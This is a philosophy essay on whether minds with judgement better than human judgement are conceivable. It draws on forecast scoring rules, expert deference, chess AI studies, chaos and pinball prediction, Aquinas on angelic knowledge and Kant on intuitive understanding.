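# Conceiving of Judgement Better Than Human Judgement, and the Limits of Conceivability Arguments

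## What it means to conceive of something, and what better judgement would be

A statement is conceivable when someone can coherently think of it as true. Philosophers have long treated conceivability as evidence about what is possible. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes argued that his mind and body are distinct because he could conceive of his mind without his body, and philosophers today argue in a similar way about consciousness, causation and the laws of nature. Their critics answer that people can think of impossible things without noticing anything wrong.

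Such arguments depend on who does the conceiving. People overlook contradictions, run out of time and may lack concepts they need. A mind with better judgement might see at once that a story they find coherent makes no sense. People disagree about whether anyone can coherently conceive of such a mind, and their disagreement is hard to follow without a clear idea of what judgement is.

### Judgement

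To judge is to decide, on the basis of reasons, what is the case or what to do. Judgement is also the capacity to do this, as when people say that a doctor has good judgement. In William Golding's *Lord of the Flies*, Ralph glimpses one of the painted hunters pursuing him and judges that it is Bill. Ball, in *Judgment*, uses the scene to illustrate judgement about what is the case, since Ralph decides who is there, not whether to run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Theory of Judgment* calls this kind cognitive judgement, and calls judgement about what to do practical judgement.

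Judging well requires the right kind of reasons. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, defines a reason as a consideration that bears on a question, and uses a murder story to show how easily we confuse whether a belief is true with whether it would be good to have. A butler's wish for revenge bears on whether he committed the murder. Now suppose a witness's life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, and the witness is a terrible liar. The witness has an excellent reason to want to believe in the butler's innocence. But that reason bears on whether the belief would be good to have, so the witness could find it convincing without believing him innocent. Benefiting from convenient beliefs therefore does not make a mind's judgement good.

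A lucky guess is not good judgement. The philosopher Ernest Sosa, whose account Ball discusses, compares judging with archery. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. Guessers and judges both try to hit the target, but judges try to hit it through competence. Ball also sets out a rival view, on which to judge is to activate a belief, whether new or long-held. On both views a judgement can be false; if it couldn't, ranking judges would make no sense.

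Judgement is superior if it is right more often, or about more things, than the best human judgement on the same questions. For example, a physician would have superior judgement within medicine if she diagnosed a thousand patients more accurately than the best of her colleagues could.

### Three ways of surpassing human judgement

A mind might do better than people by reasoning as they do, but faster and with fewer mistakes. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, calls the case where only speed differs "weak superhumanity". At a million times human speed, a mind like ours would get through a year of thought in about half a minute. Making fewer mistakes belongs in the same category, since a mind with that much time could check a long calculation repeatedly. Vinge suspects that the profound difference would come from something other than speed. He imagines a dog's mind running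 at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. The example makes it plausible that some limits come from a mind's concepts rather than a lack of time, though it proves nothing about minds above ours.

Another way of doing better is to reason with concepts that people lack but could learn. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in a program that taught itself chess and plays far better than any human. They list computing power, new ways of reasoning over what people already know, and knowledge that people lack as possible sources of such ability. To look for the last two, they searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They kept a pattern only if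 a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples and AlphaZero's games expressed it better than human games did. In one position found this way, most players would capture with a rook and keep attacking the enemy king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board, which is slow but is the only plan that keeps the advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles built on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen patterns, stayed level on three and fell on two. The study had only four players and no untaught group for comparison, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for odd moves in general.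 The result is still decent evidence that humans can learn some of what makes AlphaZero stronger.

The remaining possibility is a mind that reasons with concepts no human could ever acquire. No human can give an example of such a concept because, as Rescher observes in *Conceivability*, people cannot give concrete examples of what is inconceivable to them. At best, they can consider that a dog can never be taught what a prime number is, and wonder whether they are similarly limited compared with some other mind. It is also easy to mistake a concept someone lacks for one they could never acquire. In Rescher's example, Aristotle could not conceive of X-rays, but he presumably could have learned about them with the right teachers.

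The same caution applies to machines. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers. In the deeper layers, which account for its superior play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. The network has moved away from the concepts that chess players now use, but this does not show whether players could learn whatever has replaced them. The AlphaZero experiment cannot settle the question either, because its test of teachability removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts before any grandmaster saw them.

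### Supposing, describing, imagining, understanding

Much of the argument about better minds depends on what people are doing when they say they can conceive of one. They may only be supposing that there is such a mind. A mathematician who wants to prove that the square root of two is not a fraction begins by supposing that it is one, and derives a contradiction. The mathematician can do this because, as Hieronymi's contrast with belief explains, someone who merely supposes something need not be ready to say what shows it to be true, as a believer must. Since people can suppose impossible things as easily as possible ones, supposing something is no evidence that it is possible.

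Describing something means stating conditions that it meets. A description can be accurate even if nobody can identify the thing it describes. For example, nobody can say which integer will never be specifically thought of by anyone, but as Rescher notes, there surely is one, because there are infinitely many integers and thinkers can think of only finitely many.

Imagining something usually involves more than supposing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers sometimes distinguish the two by imagining's "quasi-sensory or positive representation" of the thing. Nobody can picture a polygon with a thousand sides, but Rescher rightly says that we can conceive of one by describing it and supposing that it is possible. Being unable to picture something is therefore a poor reason to call it inconceivable.

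To understand a thing, one has to get its important features right and see how they are related, so it is possible to say true things about something without understanding it. Anaximander, a Greek philosopher of the sixth century BC, presumably knew that the sun is brighter than the moon, but he didn't understand the sun. According to Rescher, he thought it was a flaming spoke of a great wheel of fire around the earth.

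In philosophy, to conceive of something is to think of it coherently as being the case, which takes more than supposing it but less than understanding it. Philosophers make this definition more precise in different ways. Some require only that reasoning not rule the thing out, while others require that the thinker be able to imagine a coherent situation in which it holds. Rescher also calls a fact inconceivable to anyone who is totally convinced of the contrary, so that flying pigs are inconceivable to most of us. This usage is best set aside because it concerns how sure people are. A flying pig involves no contradiction, and it counts as conceivable in arguments about possibility.

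### The novice and the grandmaster

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what a weak chess player can mean by calling Garry Kasparov a better player than some ordinary grandmaster. The weak player cannot predict Kasparov's moves. He would guess the best move he could find himself, and he would guess the same move for the other grandmaster in the same position. His belief still has content, because he expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov. A draw or a loss would be evidence against his belief.

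Yudkowsky compares this to a ride to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict any of the turns, but he can confidently predict that they will reach the airport. For this, he needs to know where the driver means to go and that the driver knows the city well enough to get there. He does not need to know the route or even the starting point.

The novice describes Kasparov's mind from outside, because he can say what it achieves but cannot think as it does. To grasp that mind from within, he would have to follow the reasoning that leads to the moves, or carry it out himself. This differs from imagining being Kasparov. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes imagining a scenario in which one is Napoleon from imagining it "from the inside", which also requires taking up Napoleon's perspective. A person can take up that perspective without getting any closer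 to following Napoleon's reasoning about where to place his guns.

One reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay thought it made a mystery of something ordinary. Anyone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the room's temperature without being able to predict when the heating will come on. Control systems reach steady results by varying what they do. The comment is correct. A description from outside, which covers results but not how they are reached, fits a thermostat as well as a champion, so it cannot by itself be a conception of judgement, which also involves reasons. It also leaves out how a superior mind is superior. A novice who loses every game cannot tell whether his opponent calculates faster, has ideas he could learn, or has ideas he never could.

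The novice can overcome that ignorance by taking lessons, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves partly overcame theirs. If some concepts were beyond all human learning, people could only describe them from outside.

### Possibility, the a priori and the three steps

Some facts concern how things are, and others concern how they could or could not have been. *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Mary, who wore a white dress to a party. She could have worn a red dress, but not one that was red and green all over at the same time. Something is metaphysically possible if it could have been the case in the widest objective sense, even if the laws of nature rule it out. For example, it is physically impossible for material objects to travel faster than light, but it is metaphysically possible if the laws could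 have been different. Similarly, the actual laws may not allow any brain or machine to house a mind with unlimited memory, though such a mind might still be metaphysically possible. Sydney Shoemaker disputes this distinction, arguing that metaphysical and physical possibility coincide. If he is right, a mind that the laws of nature rule out is also metaphysically impossible.

A truth is a priori if it can be known by reasoning alone, without evidence from experience. For example, we can know a priori that no bachelor is married. We can't know a priori that Hesperus, the evening star, is Phosphorus, the morning star, because people had to discover that both are the planet Venus. Saul Kripke argued in 1971 that this identity is still necessary, because if Hesperus is Phosphorus, they could not have been different bodies. On his account, reasoning alone can fail to rule out something that could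 never have been the case.

A conceivability argument normally moves from what someone can conceive to what is possible, and then to what things are. Descartes can conceive of his mind without his body. He infers that the mind could exist without the body, and therefore that the mind is not the body, because nothing can exist without itself. An argument about judgement can take the same form. We can conceive of a mind that is right on some question where every human, however careful, is wrong. We infer that such a mind is possible, and therefore that the agreement of human judges cannot be what makes a judgement right. In both cases the conclusion follows fairly easily once the possibility is granted, and most of the dispute is about whether conceivability shows possibility. The argument about judgement has an extra weakness in its first step, because we may be conceiving of the better mind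 only by describing it from outside.

The inference from conceivability to possibility links the question about better minds to the question about conceivability. In 1990 no mathematician could rule out a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to a third, and likewise for every higher power. A counterexample was therefore conceivable in a weak sense, but the proof Andrew Wiles completed in 1994 showed that none was possible. Defenders of conceivability arguments therefore appeal to a stronger notion, ideal conceivability, which is conceivability that no better reasoning could overturn. This notion can be no clearer than our idea of reasoning better than ours. Yet a common reason for thinking that a far better reasoner is possible is that we seem able to conceive of one. How much of a problem this is depends on how the better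 reasoner surpasses us. If it only works faster and makes fewer mistakes, people can approach its verdicts by checking for longer, but if it uses concepts that no human could acquire, no amount of human checking will reveal whether it would agree.

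## Better judgement defined by its results

A weak chess player can believe that Kasparov will win without knowing how he will do it. This suggests an argument that we can conceive of judgement better than our own. If better judgement is whatever gets better results, then anyone who can say what better results are can coherently think of a mind that gets them, even if they can't follow its reasoning. The argument depends on having a way to compare results.

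### Scoring forecasts

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, remarked that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts, partly because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The score that now bears Brier's name compares the probability *p* that a forecaster gave to each event with a number *x*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of the squared differences:

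B = (1/n) Σ (p − x)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose nine out of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 90% each time was off by 0.1 nine times and by 0.9 once. The squares of these errors average 0.09, which is her score. A forecaster who said 60% each time was off by 0.4 nine times and by 0.6 once, which gives a score of 0.18.

Squaring the differences stops forecasters from gaining by exaggeration. If we averaged the plain differences, the forecaster who said 90% would get 0.18, and someone who said 100% every time would get a better score of 0.10. With squares, the second forecaster still gets 0.10, but the first gets 0.09. If an event has probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, her expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. *Calibration in Context* (2026) calls a score strictly proper if a forecaster can expect to do best only by giving the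 true probability, as is the case here. The paper adds the penalties for an event happening and for it not happening, which doubles the figures here without changing the rankings.

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time. The forecaster who scored 0.09 is calibrated, but she has no idea which of the ten events won't happen. Someone else might be sure of eight of them and give the other two a 50% chance. If the eight happen and one of the two does, he scores 0.05. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains that meteorologists separate calibration from the ability to tell which events will happen by splitting an expected score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. The uncertainty here is 0.09, the score of someone who knows only that nine in ten such events happen.

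| Forecast for the ten events | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for all | 0.09 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 100% for all | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 90% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 100% for eight that happen, 50% for two of which one happens | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 100% for the nine that happen, 0% for the other | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

Whenever the best human score is above zero, somebody could have made a better set of forecasts, and anyone can write that set down after the events. It contains no contradiction. Ten events are too few to show skill, though, since someone tossing a coin for each has about one chance in a thousand of calling all ten correctly. A definition by results should therefore be based on how a mind would score over many varied questions, where luck has little effect.

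### A judge to rely on in every decision

People consult better judges to decide what to do, so we might also define a better judge as one whose probabilities are better to act on. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues develop this idea in *Deference Done Better* (2021). On their account, a person defers to an expert if, whatever the decision, she would prefer to have it made with the expert's probabilities instead of her own. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney.

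To state the condition formally, let *C* stand for a client's probabilities and *J* for the judge's probabilities, whatever they turn out to be. The client need not know what the judge thinks, or why, so he is describing the judge from outside. According to an older principle called Reflection, he defers to the judge if, on learning that her probabilities are *j*, he would adopt them:

C(q | J = j) = j(q)

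This fails when the judge has doubts about her own expertise. Suppose she is only 70% sure that her opinions are the ones to trust. If the client learns that they are, he becomes 100% sure of it, so he no longer agrees with her.

A common repair, New Reflection, requires the client to adopt the opinions the judge would have if she too learned that hers were the ones to trust. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. In a simple example, either A or B is true, the client considers them equally likely, and the judge always gives 80% to the false one. If she learned that hers were the opinions to trust, she could work out which was true. The client therefore satisfies New Reflection, even though the judge would lose every bet she made for him.

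Their own condition, Value, is that for every decision, the client expects the judge's choice to do at least as well as any option he could pick himself. They prove that it is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call Total Trust. If C(X) and J(X) are the client's and the judge's estimates of some quantity *X*, then for every quantity and every threshold *t*:

C(X | J(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

For example, if the client learns only that the judge expects at least 20 millimetres of rain, he should expect at least 20 millimetres too. Dorst and colleagues also prove that the client defers in this way exactly when he expects the judge's estimates to be more accurate than his own on every strictly proper measure of accuracy, except where the two are sure to agree.

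Expecting a forecaster to get a better Brier score is not enough reason to let her decide. One of their counterexamples can be put in terms of the weather. A client gives 40% to rain, 10% to snow and 50% to a dry day. He knows that if the day is going to be wet, the forecaster will say 90% rain and 10% snow, and that if it is going to be dry, she will give the same probabilities as he does. On the question of rain, he expects to score 0.24 himself and expects her to score 0.165, where lower is better. He also expects her to do no worse than he does on any other question about the day. But when she says 90%, he should put the chance of rain at only 80%. Suppose a ticket that pays a pound if it rains costs 85 pence. She would buy it whenever she said 90%, and he would lose 2.5 pence on average by letting her decide.

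Few judges are worth relying on in every decision, so the condition is more useful when restricted to a topic. *Local Trust*, an essay based on the same research, gives the example of Alice, who forecasts rain. On one day in fifteen she says 100%, and it always rains. On a third of days she says 75%, and it rains on 70% of them. On two fifths of days she says 25%, and it rains on 25% of them. On the remaining fifth she says 0%, and it never rains. Without her, the client would give rain a probability of 40%.

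Alice is slightly overconfident when she says 75%, but the client should still let her bet for him instead of relying on his own 40%. If a ticket that pays a pound costs 72 pence, he would never buy one himself. Alice would buy it whenever she said 75% or 100%, for an average gain of 1.2 pence a day. He would gain more, 1.9 pence a day, by listening to her and buying only when she says 100%. So a person can have useful information about a topic even when someone else is a better judge of it.

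These conditions describe when a client regards someone as a better judge. A gullible client can meet them when dealing with a charlatan, because they concern the client's expectations, even though the charlatan's record would show those expectations to be wrong. Together, the score and the conditions define both being a better judge and treating someone as one.

### Expecting the win without the moves

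Vinge once tried to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The Arbital entry *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the start of editor John Campbell's rejection letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to think of any brilliant plans such a character made.

Arbital uses the term Vingean uncertainty for our state of mind when we think about an agent much more intelligent than we are. We become less confident that we can predict what it will do, and more confident about how things will turn out. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. So when its programmers made it play better than they could, they gave up the ability to foresee its moves, but they still knew it would be trying to win.

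Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the point about moves into a short proof. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a mind smarter than any person, she could make the same decisions and would be as smart as that mind, which is a contradiction. The proof shows only that she cannot predict all the mind's decisions unaided. A novice can predict that Deep Blue will recapture a queen, and a person with a second copy of the program could predict many more of its moves by running the copy. Yampolskiy also allows that a person may be able to predict the smarter mind's decisions statistically, better than chance.

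Arbital uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show that predicting who will win is different from predicting moves. On each turn, RandomBlue picks a move at random, using the probabilities its human opponent would assign to Deep Blue's moves in that position. The opponent therefore has the same expectations about the next move whichever program he is playing, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and not to RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he concludes that it has probably found something good that he missed, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, he expects to win sooner.

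This also shows why calibration is not enough for good judgement. If Deep Blue has twenty legal moves, someone who gives each a 5% chance will be calibrated, even if he knows only the rules of chess.

The opponent's confidence that Deep Blue will win could come from the program's record or from knowing how it works, but not from predicting its moves. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains that the programmers knew how Deep Blue searched through possible continuations, which justified their belief that it was reasoning effectively towards a win. A mind deciding whether to change its own way of thinking is in a similar position, although attempts to formalise its reasoning run into the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty in trusting one's own proofs.

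People can sometimes recognise great ability without knowing what it is for. Arbital gives the example of people finding a well-designed alien machine. If it contained superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables were there to carry electricity efficiently, and they might infer that its makers were more intelligent than humans. They would not need to know what the electricity was for, but they would need to know enough physics to recognise a good cable.

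### Unforeseen answers, and checking them

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if we cannot think of all the strategies it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that such an agent need not be better than us. A program that searches options people rarely consider may keep surprising them even if it is less competent than they are. So surprising answers are evidence of better judgement only if they also turn out well.

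Arbital uses the term strong cognitive uncontainability for cases where an agent knows facts we don't and uses them to make plans we would not recognise as good even if we saw them. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might understand a scheme for running river water over its surfaces. But a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them, because they would not know the facts that explain why it works.

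They would still notice the cool air if somebody ran the machine. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing by each prime in turn, starting from 2, takes 23 divisions, while checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. A person can therefore have good reason to accept an answer she could never have found, much as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves could learn from plans they had missed.

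The two cases differ in when people can check the result. Anyone who can multiply can check the factors before relying on them, but the eleventh-century household has to run the air conditioner before it can tell whether it works well. If a plan is dangerous or can only be tried once, it is little help that its success would be obvious afterwards. This matters for proposals to hand difficult questions to better minds, since some of the answers may be impossible to check in advance.

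### Questions with no room for better judgement

On some questions, no mind could do much better than people do. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two ways this can happen. People may already be nearly perfect at a task, or the task may be so hard that even an arbitrarily intelligent mind would be bad at it.

Noughts and crosses is one of the easy tasks. A person who knows the basic strategies can always force a draw, so even a perfect player cannot beat her. She can also work out the best moves herself, so she has little uncertainty about how the perfect player will play. Arbital adds that this holds only while the players stick to the game. A machine that could bribe a bystander to punch its opponent would have an option outside the rules.

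Chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially, provide tasks of the hard kind. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks. Suppose we know the ball's path only to within a small distance *d*. Because the disks are curved, two paths that far apart hit a disk of radius *R* at slightly different angles and leave it in directions that differ by at least 2d/R. When they reach the next disk, a distance *L* away, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. If *R* is 2 centimetres and *L* is 5 centimetres, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a disk.

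Greater precision helps very little. If the error grows fivefold with each bounce, measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely lets someone predict fewer than nine extra bounces. Quantum mechanics also limits how precisely anyone can set the ball's position and speed together. Once the measurements no longer help predict the outcome, the best forecast is how often each outcome happens in the long run. A careful person could give the same forecast, and no mind could better tell which outcome will happen in a given case. Weather forecasts have a similar limit, and according to Heninger and Johnson, simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. A better mind might still find statistical patterns that people have missed.

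Heninger also concludes that chaos limits how well anyone can play pinball, because people cannot plan to perform consistently well if they cannot predict what will happen. A reader commenting on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that this does not follow. Professional players catch the ball and send it up ramps where its path is predictable, as Heninger acknowledges. Another reader quoted the writer Gwern's claim that professionals can go for days without losing a ball. People can also control chaotic systems without predicting them far ahead. Fast feedback keeps the turbulent plasma in a fusion reactor in place, though nobody can predict where each part will go.

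The objection is correct. The pinball calculation limits how well any mind could forecast a ball that nobody touches, but good judgement about what to do includes keeping the ball away from the disks. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, another reply to such arguments, adds that if the prevalence of chaos made planning impossible, humans could not plan either. Humans can plan because much of the world is regular, and we cannot infer from the existence of chaos how much of that regularity they have yet to discover.

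### Disagreement about the score

Two strictly proper scores can rank forecasters differently even when everyone agrees about what happened. The logarithmic score's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In the example of the ten events, the forecaster who said 100% every time has a better Brier score than the one who said 60%. But her logarithmic penalty is infinite, because she gave zero probability to something that happened, while his averages about 0.55. Which of them is the better judge depends on how bad it is to be certain and wrong.

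This is one reason Dorst and colleagues require the client to expect the judge to do better on every proper measure. Their requirement removes the need to choose a measure, but it leaves some pairs of judges unranked, because the client may expect one judge to do better on some measures and the other to do better on the rest.

The difficulty is greater with moral questions, because there is no event to compare an answer with. Suppose two people disagree about whether it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has died. If such questions have correct answers, one of them may be right more often, and her judgement is then superior by this definition. But we can't find out which of them it is by scoring their answers. People who think moral questions have no correct answers should deny that anyone's moral judgement is superior in this sense.

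A further problem is how to combine scores on different subjects. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and that it can't be reduced to a single scale without arbitrary choices, because there are vastly many kinds of goals and environments and no privileged way to sort and weigh them. One model of intelligence might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally plausible model might give it a very different score.

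The weights given to different subjects can change which judge is better. Suppose one judge has a Brier score of 0.05 in medicine and 0.20 in law, while another scores 0.10 in both. If the subjects count equally, the first judge averages 0.125, so the second is better. If medicine counts three times as much as law, the first averages 0.0875, so the first is better.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence strange if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar to us. They expect AI systems to be like this, with superhuman insight alongside errors that few humans would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They point out that people fall for optical illusions, and that this might look just as ridiculous to a mind that did not. We can therefore infer little about a mind's judgement elsewhere from a single absurd mistake or a single brilliant success.

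Their argument makes it hard to say what it means for one mind to have better judgement overall when each mind is better at some subjects. It does not affect comparisons within a subject, or between humans and a mind that beats them on every subject, because such a mind comes out ahead however the subjects are weighted. They doubt that AI will reach this point, since they think a mixture of great strengths and odd weaknesses is much more likely. That is a reason to doubt that such a mind will exist, but not to think the idea of it is incoherent.

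### A record and the mind behind it

Defining better judgement by its results is enough to refute the claim that we cannot conceive of judgement better than ours at all. On questions where people make mistakes and later events show who was right, we can say exactly what doing better would mean, and chess programs already play better than people do.

A description of a superhuman record can sound clear even though the record is impossible. Suppose a man listens to a forecast of whether he will raise his hand and then always does the opposite. There is always a fact about what he does, so a forecaster who kept quiet could be right every time. But it is a contradiction for a forecaster to always tell him her forecast and always be right.

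A record also leaves out the reasons behind the answers. Someone who reads the correct answers from a book will get a perfect score without judging anything, so to conceive of superior judgement we must also suppose that the mind reaches its answers through competence. We learn no more about what that competence is like from the score than a novice learns about Kasparov's from losing to him.

The definition also assumes that there is something to be right about. The earlier argument was that human agreement cannot be what makes a judgement right, because we can conceive of a mind that is right where every careful human is wrong. Such a mind is easy to conceive of for weather forecasts, since it can stay dry even when everyone agrees that it will rain. But someone who thinks that careful human agreement is what makes moral judgements right will reply that no mind could have a better moral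 record than that agreement. If we insist that one could, we are assuming what the argument was meant to prove.

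## Minds whose thinking has a different form from ours

A score measures how often a mind is right, so two minds with the same score could think in different ways. Philosophers have tried to describe minds that differ from ours in kind. Some of these minds know things without working them out, some reason by other laws, and some have thoughts that nobody could put into a human language. Critics reply that if we take away enough of the features of our own thinking, we are no longer describing a mind.

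### Knowing without reasoning

In the thirteenth century, the theologian Thomas Aquinas tried to describe how angels know things. His account of an intellect better than ours is useful whether or not angels exist. In *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he says that people reach the truth by moving from something they know to something they did not know, while an angel who grasps a principle sees at once everything that follows from it. A student who has learned Euclid's axioms still has to work out that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but an angel would see this in the axioms.

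Aquinas says something similar about simple statements. A person judges that whales are mammals by joining the idea of a mammal to the idea of a whale, and judges that whales are not fish by separating the idea of a fish from the idea of a whale. We need these steps because we do not take in everything about a thing when we first understand what it is. An angel who understood what a whale is would thereby know everything that the nature of whales includes or excludes.

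Aquinas holds that angels know what a piece of reasoning is and see effects in their causes, but never learn anything new by reasoning. This is his reply to the objection that angels must be able to reason if people can, because a higher power can do whatever a lower one can. He also says that angels speak to people in ordinary affirmative and negative sentences. They can therefore express what they know in our form without knowing it that way themselves.

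An angel of this kind can still judge on the basis of reasons, because a principle can be its reason for a conclusion even if the angel grasps both at the same time. Aquinas also holds that demons, who are fallen angels, can be wrong about what God will do, though never about the natures of things. For example, a demon who sees a dead man may suppose that he will not rise again. People can have opinions on that question too, so it makes sense to ask whether demons or people are more often right about it.

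It is harder to say how an angel differs from a mind that reasons as we do at enormous speed. From outside they might look the same, since both would answer immediately. We have some grasp of the difference from our own experience, because we sometimes take in several things at once. Aquinas's example is understanding the subject and predicate of a sentence as parts of one thought, and most people can also see that there are three apples on a table without counting them. But Euclid's axioms have infinitely many consequences, and nobody can learn from experiences like these what it would be like to see all those consequences at once.

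According to *Angelic Nature And Knowledge*, the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus held that angels can reason too, so not everyone who believed in angels thought that a superior intellect would do without reasoning.

### An understanding that needs no senses

Immanuel Kant describes a stranger intellect in *Critique of Judgment §§75-77* (1790). He holds that human knowledge requires two separate abilities. Our senses present particular things to us, and our understanding thinks about them through general concepts. A concept does not determine which things fall under it. As Leech (2014) points out in *Making Modal Distinctions*, the concept of a dog contains no information about all the particular kinds of dog there might be. We can also think of a blue swan even if none exists. Kant believes that we distinguish the possible from the actual because of this gap between thinking of things and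 being presented with them.

An intuitive understanding would have no such gap. Leech suggests thinking of it as a mind in which the two abilities are one, so that its thoughts present particular things directly. She then asks how it could know anything, since it has no senses with which to check whether anything corresponds to its thoughts. It could assume without grounds that something always does, or admit that it may know nothing. It avoids both only if its thinking of a thing guarantees that the thing exists, perhaps by creating it.

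Such a mind would not need the idea of something that could have existed but does not. If we asked it whether there could have been blue swans, it would not understand the question. It also could not wrongly think that something exists. Judging means settling a question that has more than one possible answer, and this mind never faces such a question, so it seems wrong to call it a better judge than we are.

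Kant says that we conceive of an intuitive understanding only negatively, as one that does not work through concepts as ours does. He says that he does not have to prove that such an understanding is possible, only that the contrast with our own leads us to the idea and that the idea contains no contradiction. Leech explains that Kant distinguishes logical possibility, which requires only a consistent concept, from real possibility, which requires that there could be such a thing in the world. Kant therefore would not accept that an intuitive understanding is really possible just because we can think of one consistently.

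Some scholars doubt that Kant has a single idea here whose consistency could be assessed. Moltke Gram, whose view Leech discusses, finds three: a mind that knows things as they are apart from the senses, a mind that creates what it knows, and a mind that takes in the whole of nature at once. He also argues that the first two conflict. To be acquainted with the very things we perceive, a mind must be given them, and it is hard to see how it could also create them. Leech replies that the mind need only guarantee that its objects exist, whether or not they existed already. Her reply removes the apparent contradiction but leaves us with very little idea of how such a mind works.

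Kant thought the difference between kinds of mind mattered for science. He wrote that neither human reason nor any finite reason of the same kind, however much more powerful, could explain by mechanical causes alone how a blade of grass is produced. He thought we have to think of living things as if someone had designed them, though a different kind of understanding might not need to. Darwin's theory of natural selection later explained how living things can come to look designed without a designer. At least part of what Kant took to be a limit on all minds like ours was therefore a limit of the science of his day.

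### Finite thinkers with other basic concepts

A creature could differ from us less than an intuitive understanding does. It might need both senses and concepts, as we do, but have different forms of either. Kant held that people perceive everything in space and time, but that we cannot decide whether all other finite beings do. He also held that human thought depends on twelve basic concepts, which he called categories, such as cause. He never clearly said whether a finite thinker could have different categories.

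Gomes, Moore and Stephenson, in *On the Necessity of the Categories*, consider three positions Kant might have taken on thinkers with categories other than ours: we can know that such thinkers are possible, we can know that they are impossible, or we can know neither. They quickly dismiss the first, because if we cannot know that creatures with other forms of perception are possible, it is hard to see how we could know this about creatures with other categories.

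Kant's writings do not settle which of the remaining positions he held. In one passage he says that nobody can explain why we have exactly these categories, any more than why we perceive in space and time, which suggests that other thinkers might have different ones. But he may mean that nobody can explain why *any* finite thinker has them. Elsewhere he says that the categories apply to whatever the senses of any creature might present. This suggests that every finite thinker must use them, though a different creature might still think about the same objects with its own concepts.

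Each position also has a philosophical difficulty. Anyone who claims to know that other categories are impossible has to explain how they know it. Analysing the idea of a finite thinker would be enough only if that idea contained all twelve categories. To explain how reasoning can tell us more than analysis, Kant usually appeals to space and time, which may be peculiar to human perception. But Kant also thinks we can know that every finite thinker brings what it perceives together in a single consciousness. If he is right, anyone who says we cannot know whether all finite thinkers share our categories has to explain why we can know one but not the other.

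Gomes and colleagues discuss Stephen Engstrom's argument that categories other than ours are impossible. Kant says that we can represent something as a thinker only by transferring our own consciousness to it. Engstrom takes our consciousness to depend on the categories, so he concludes that we cannot represent a thinker who lacks them, and that there could be no such thinker. Gomes and colleagues respond that being unable to represent something does not normally make it impossible. Engstrom's conclusion would follow only if analysis showed that the description of such a thinker contradicts itself.

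Perhaps Kant thought that nobody could ever find out which position is right. Gomes and colleagues argue that he could not consistently have claimed to know this. They think he was committed to the principle that if we are able to know something in philosophy, we are also able to know that we are able to. Let *N* be the claim that we can know that finite thinkers with other categories are impossible. The argument then goes as follows:

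1. By Kant's principle, if *N* is true, we can know that it is true.
2. Suppose that we cannot know whether *N* is true.
3. Then *N* is false, since if it were true we could know it.
4. So anyone who knew both Kant's principle and the supposition in step 2 could work out that *N* is false, and would then know whether *N* is true. This contradicts the supposition.

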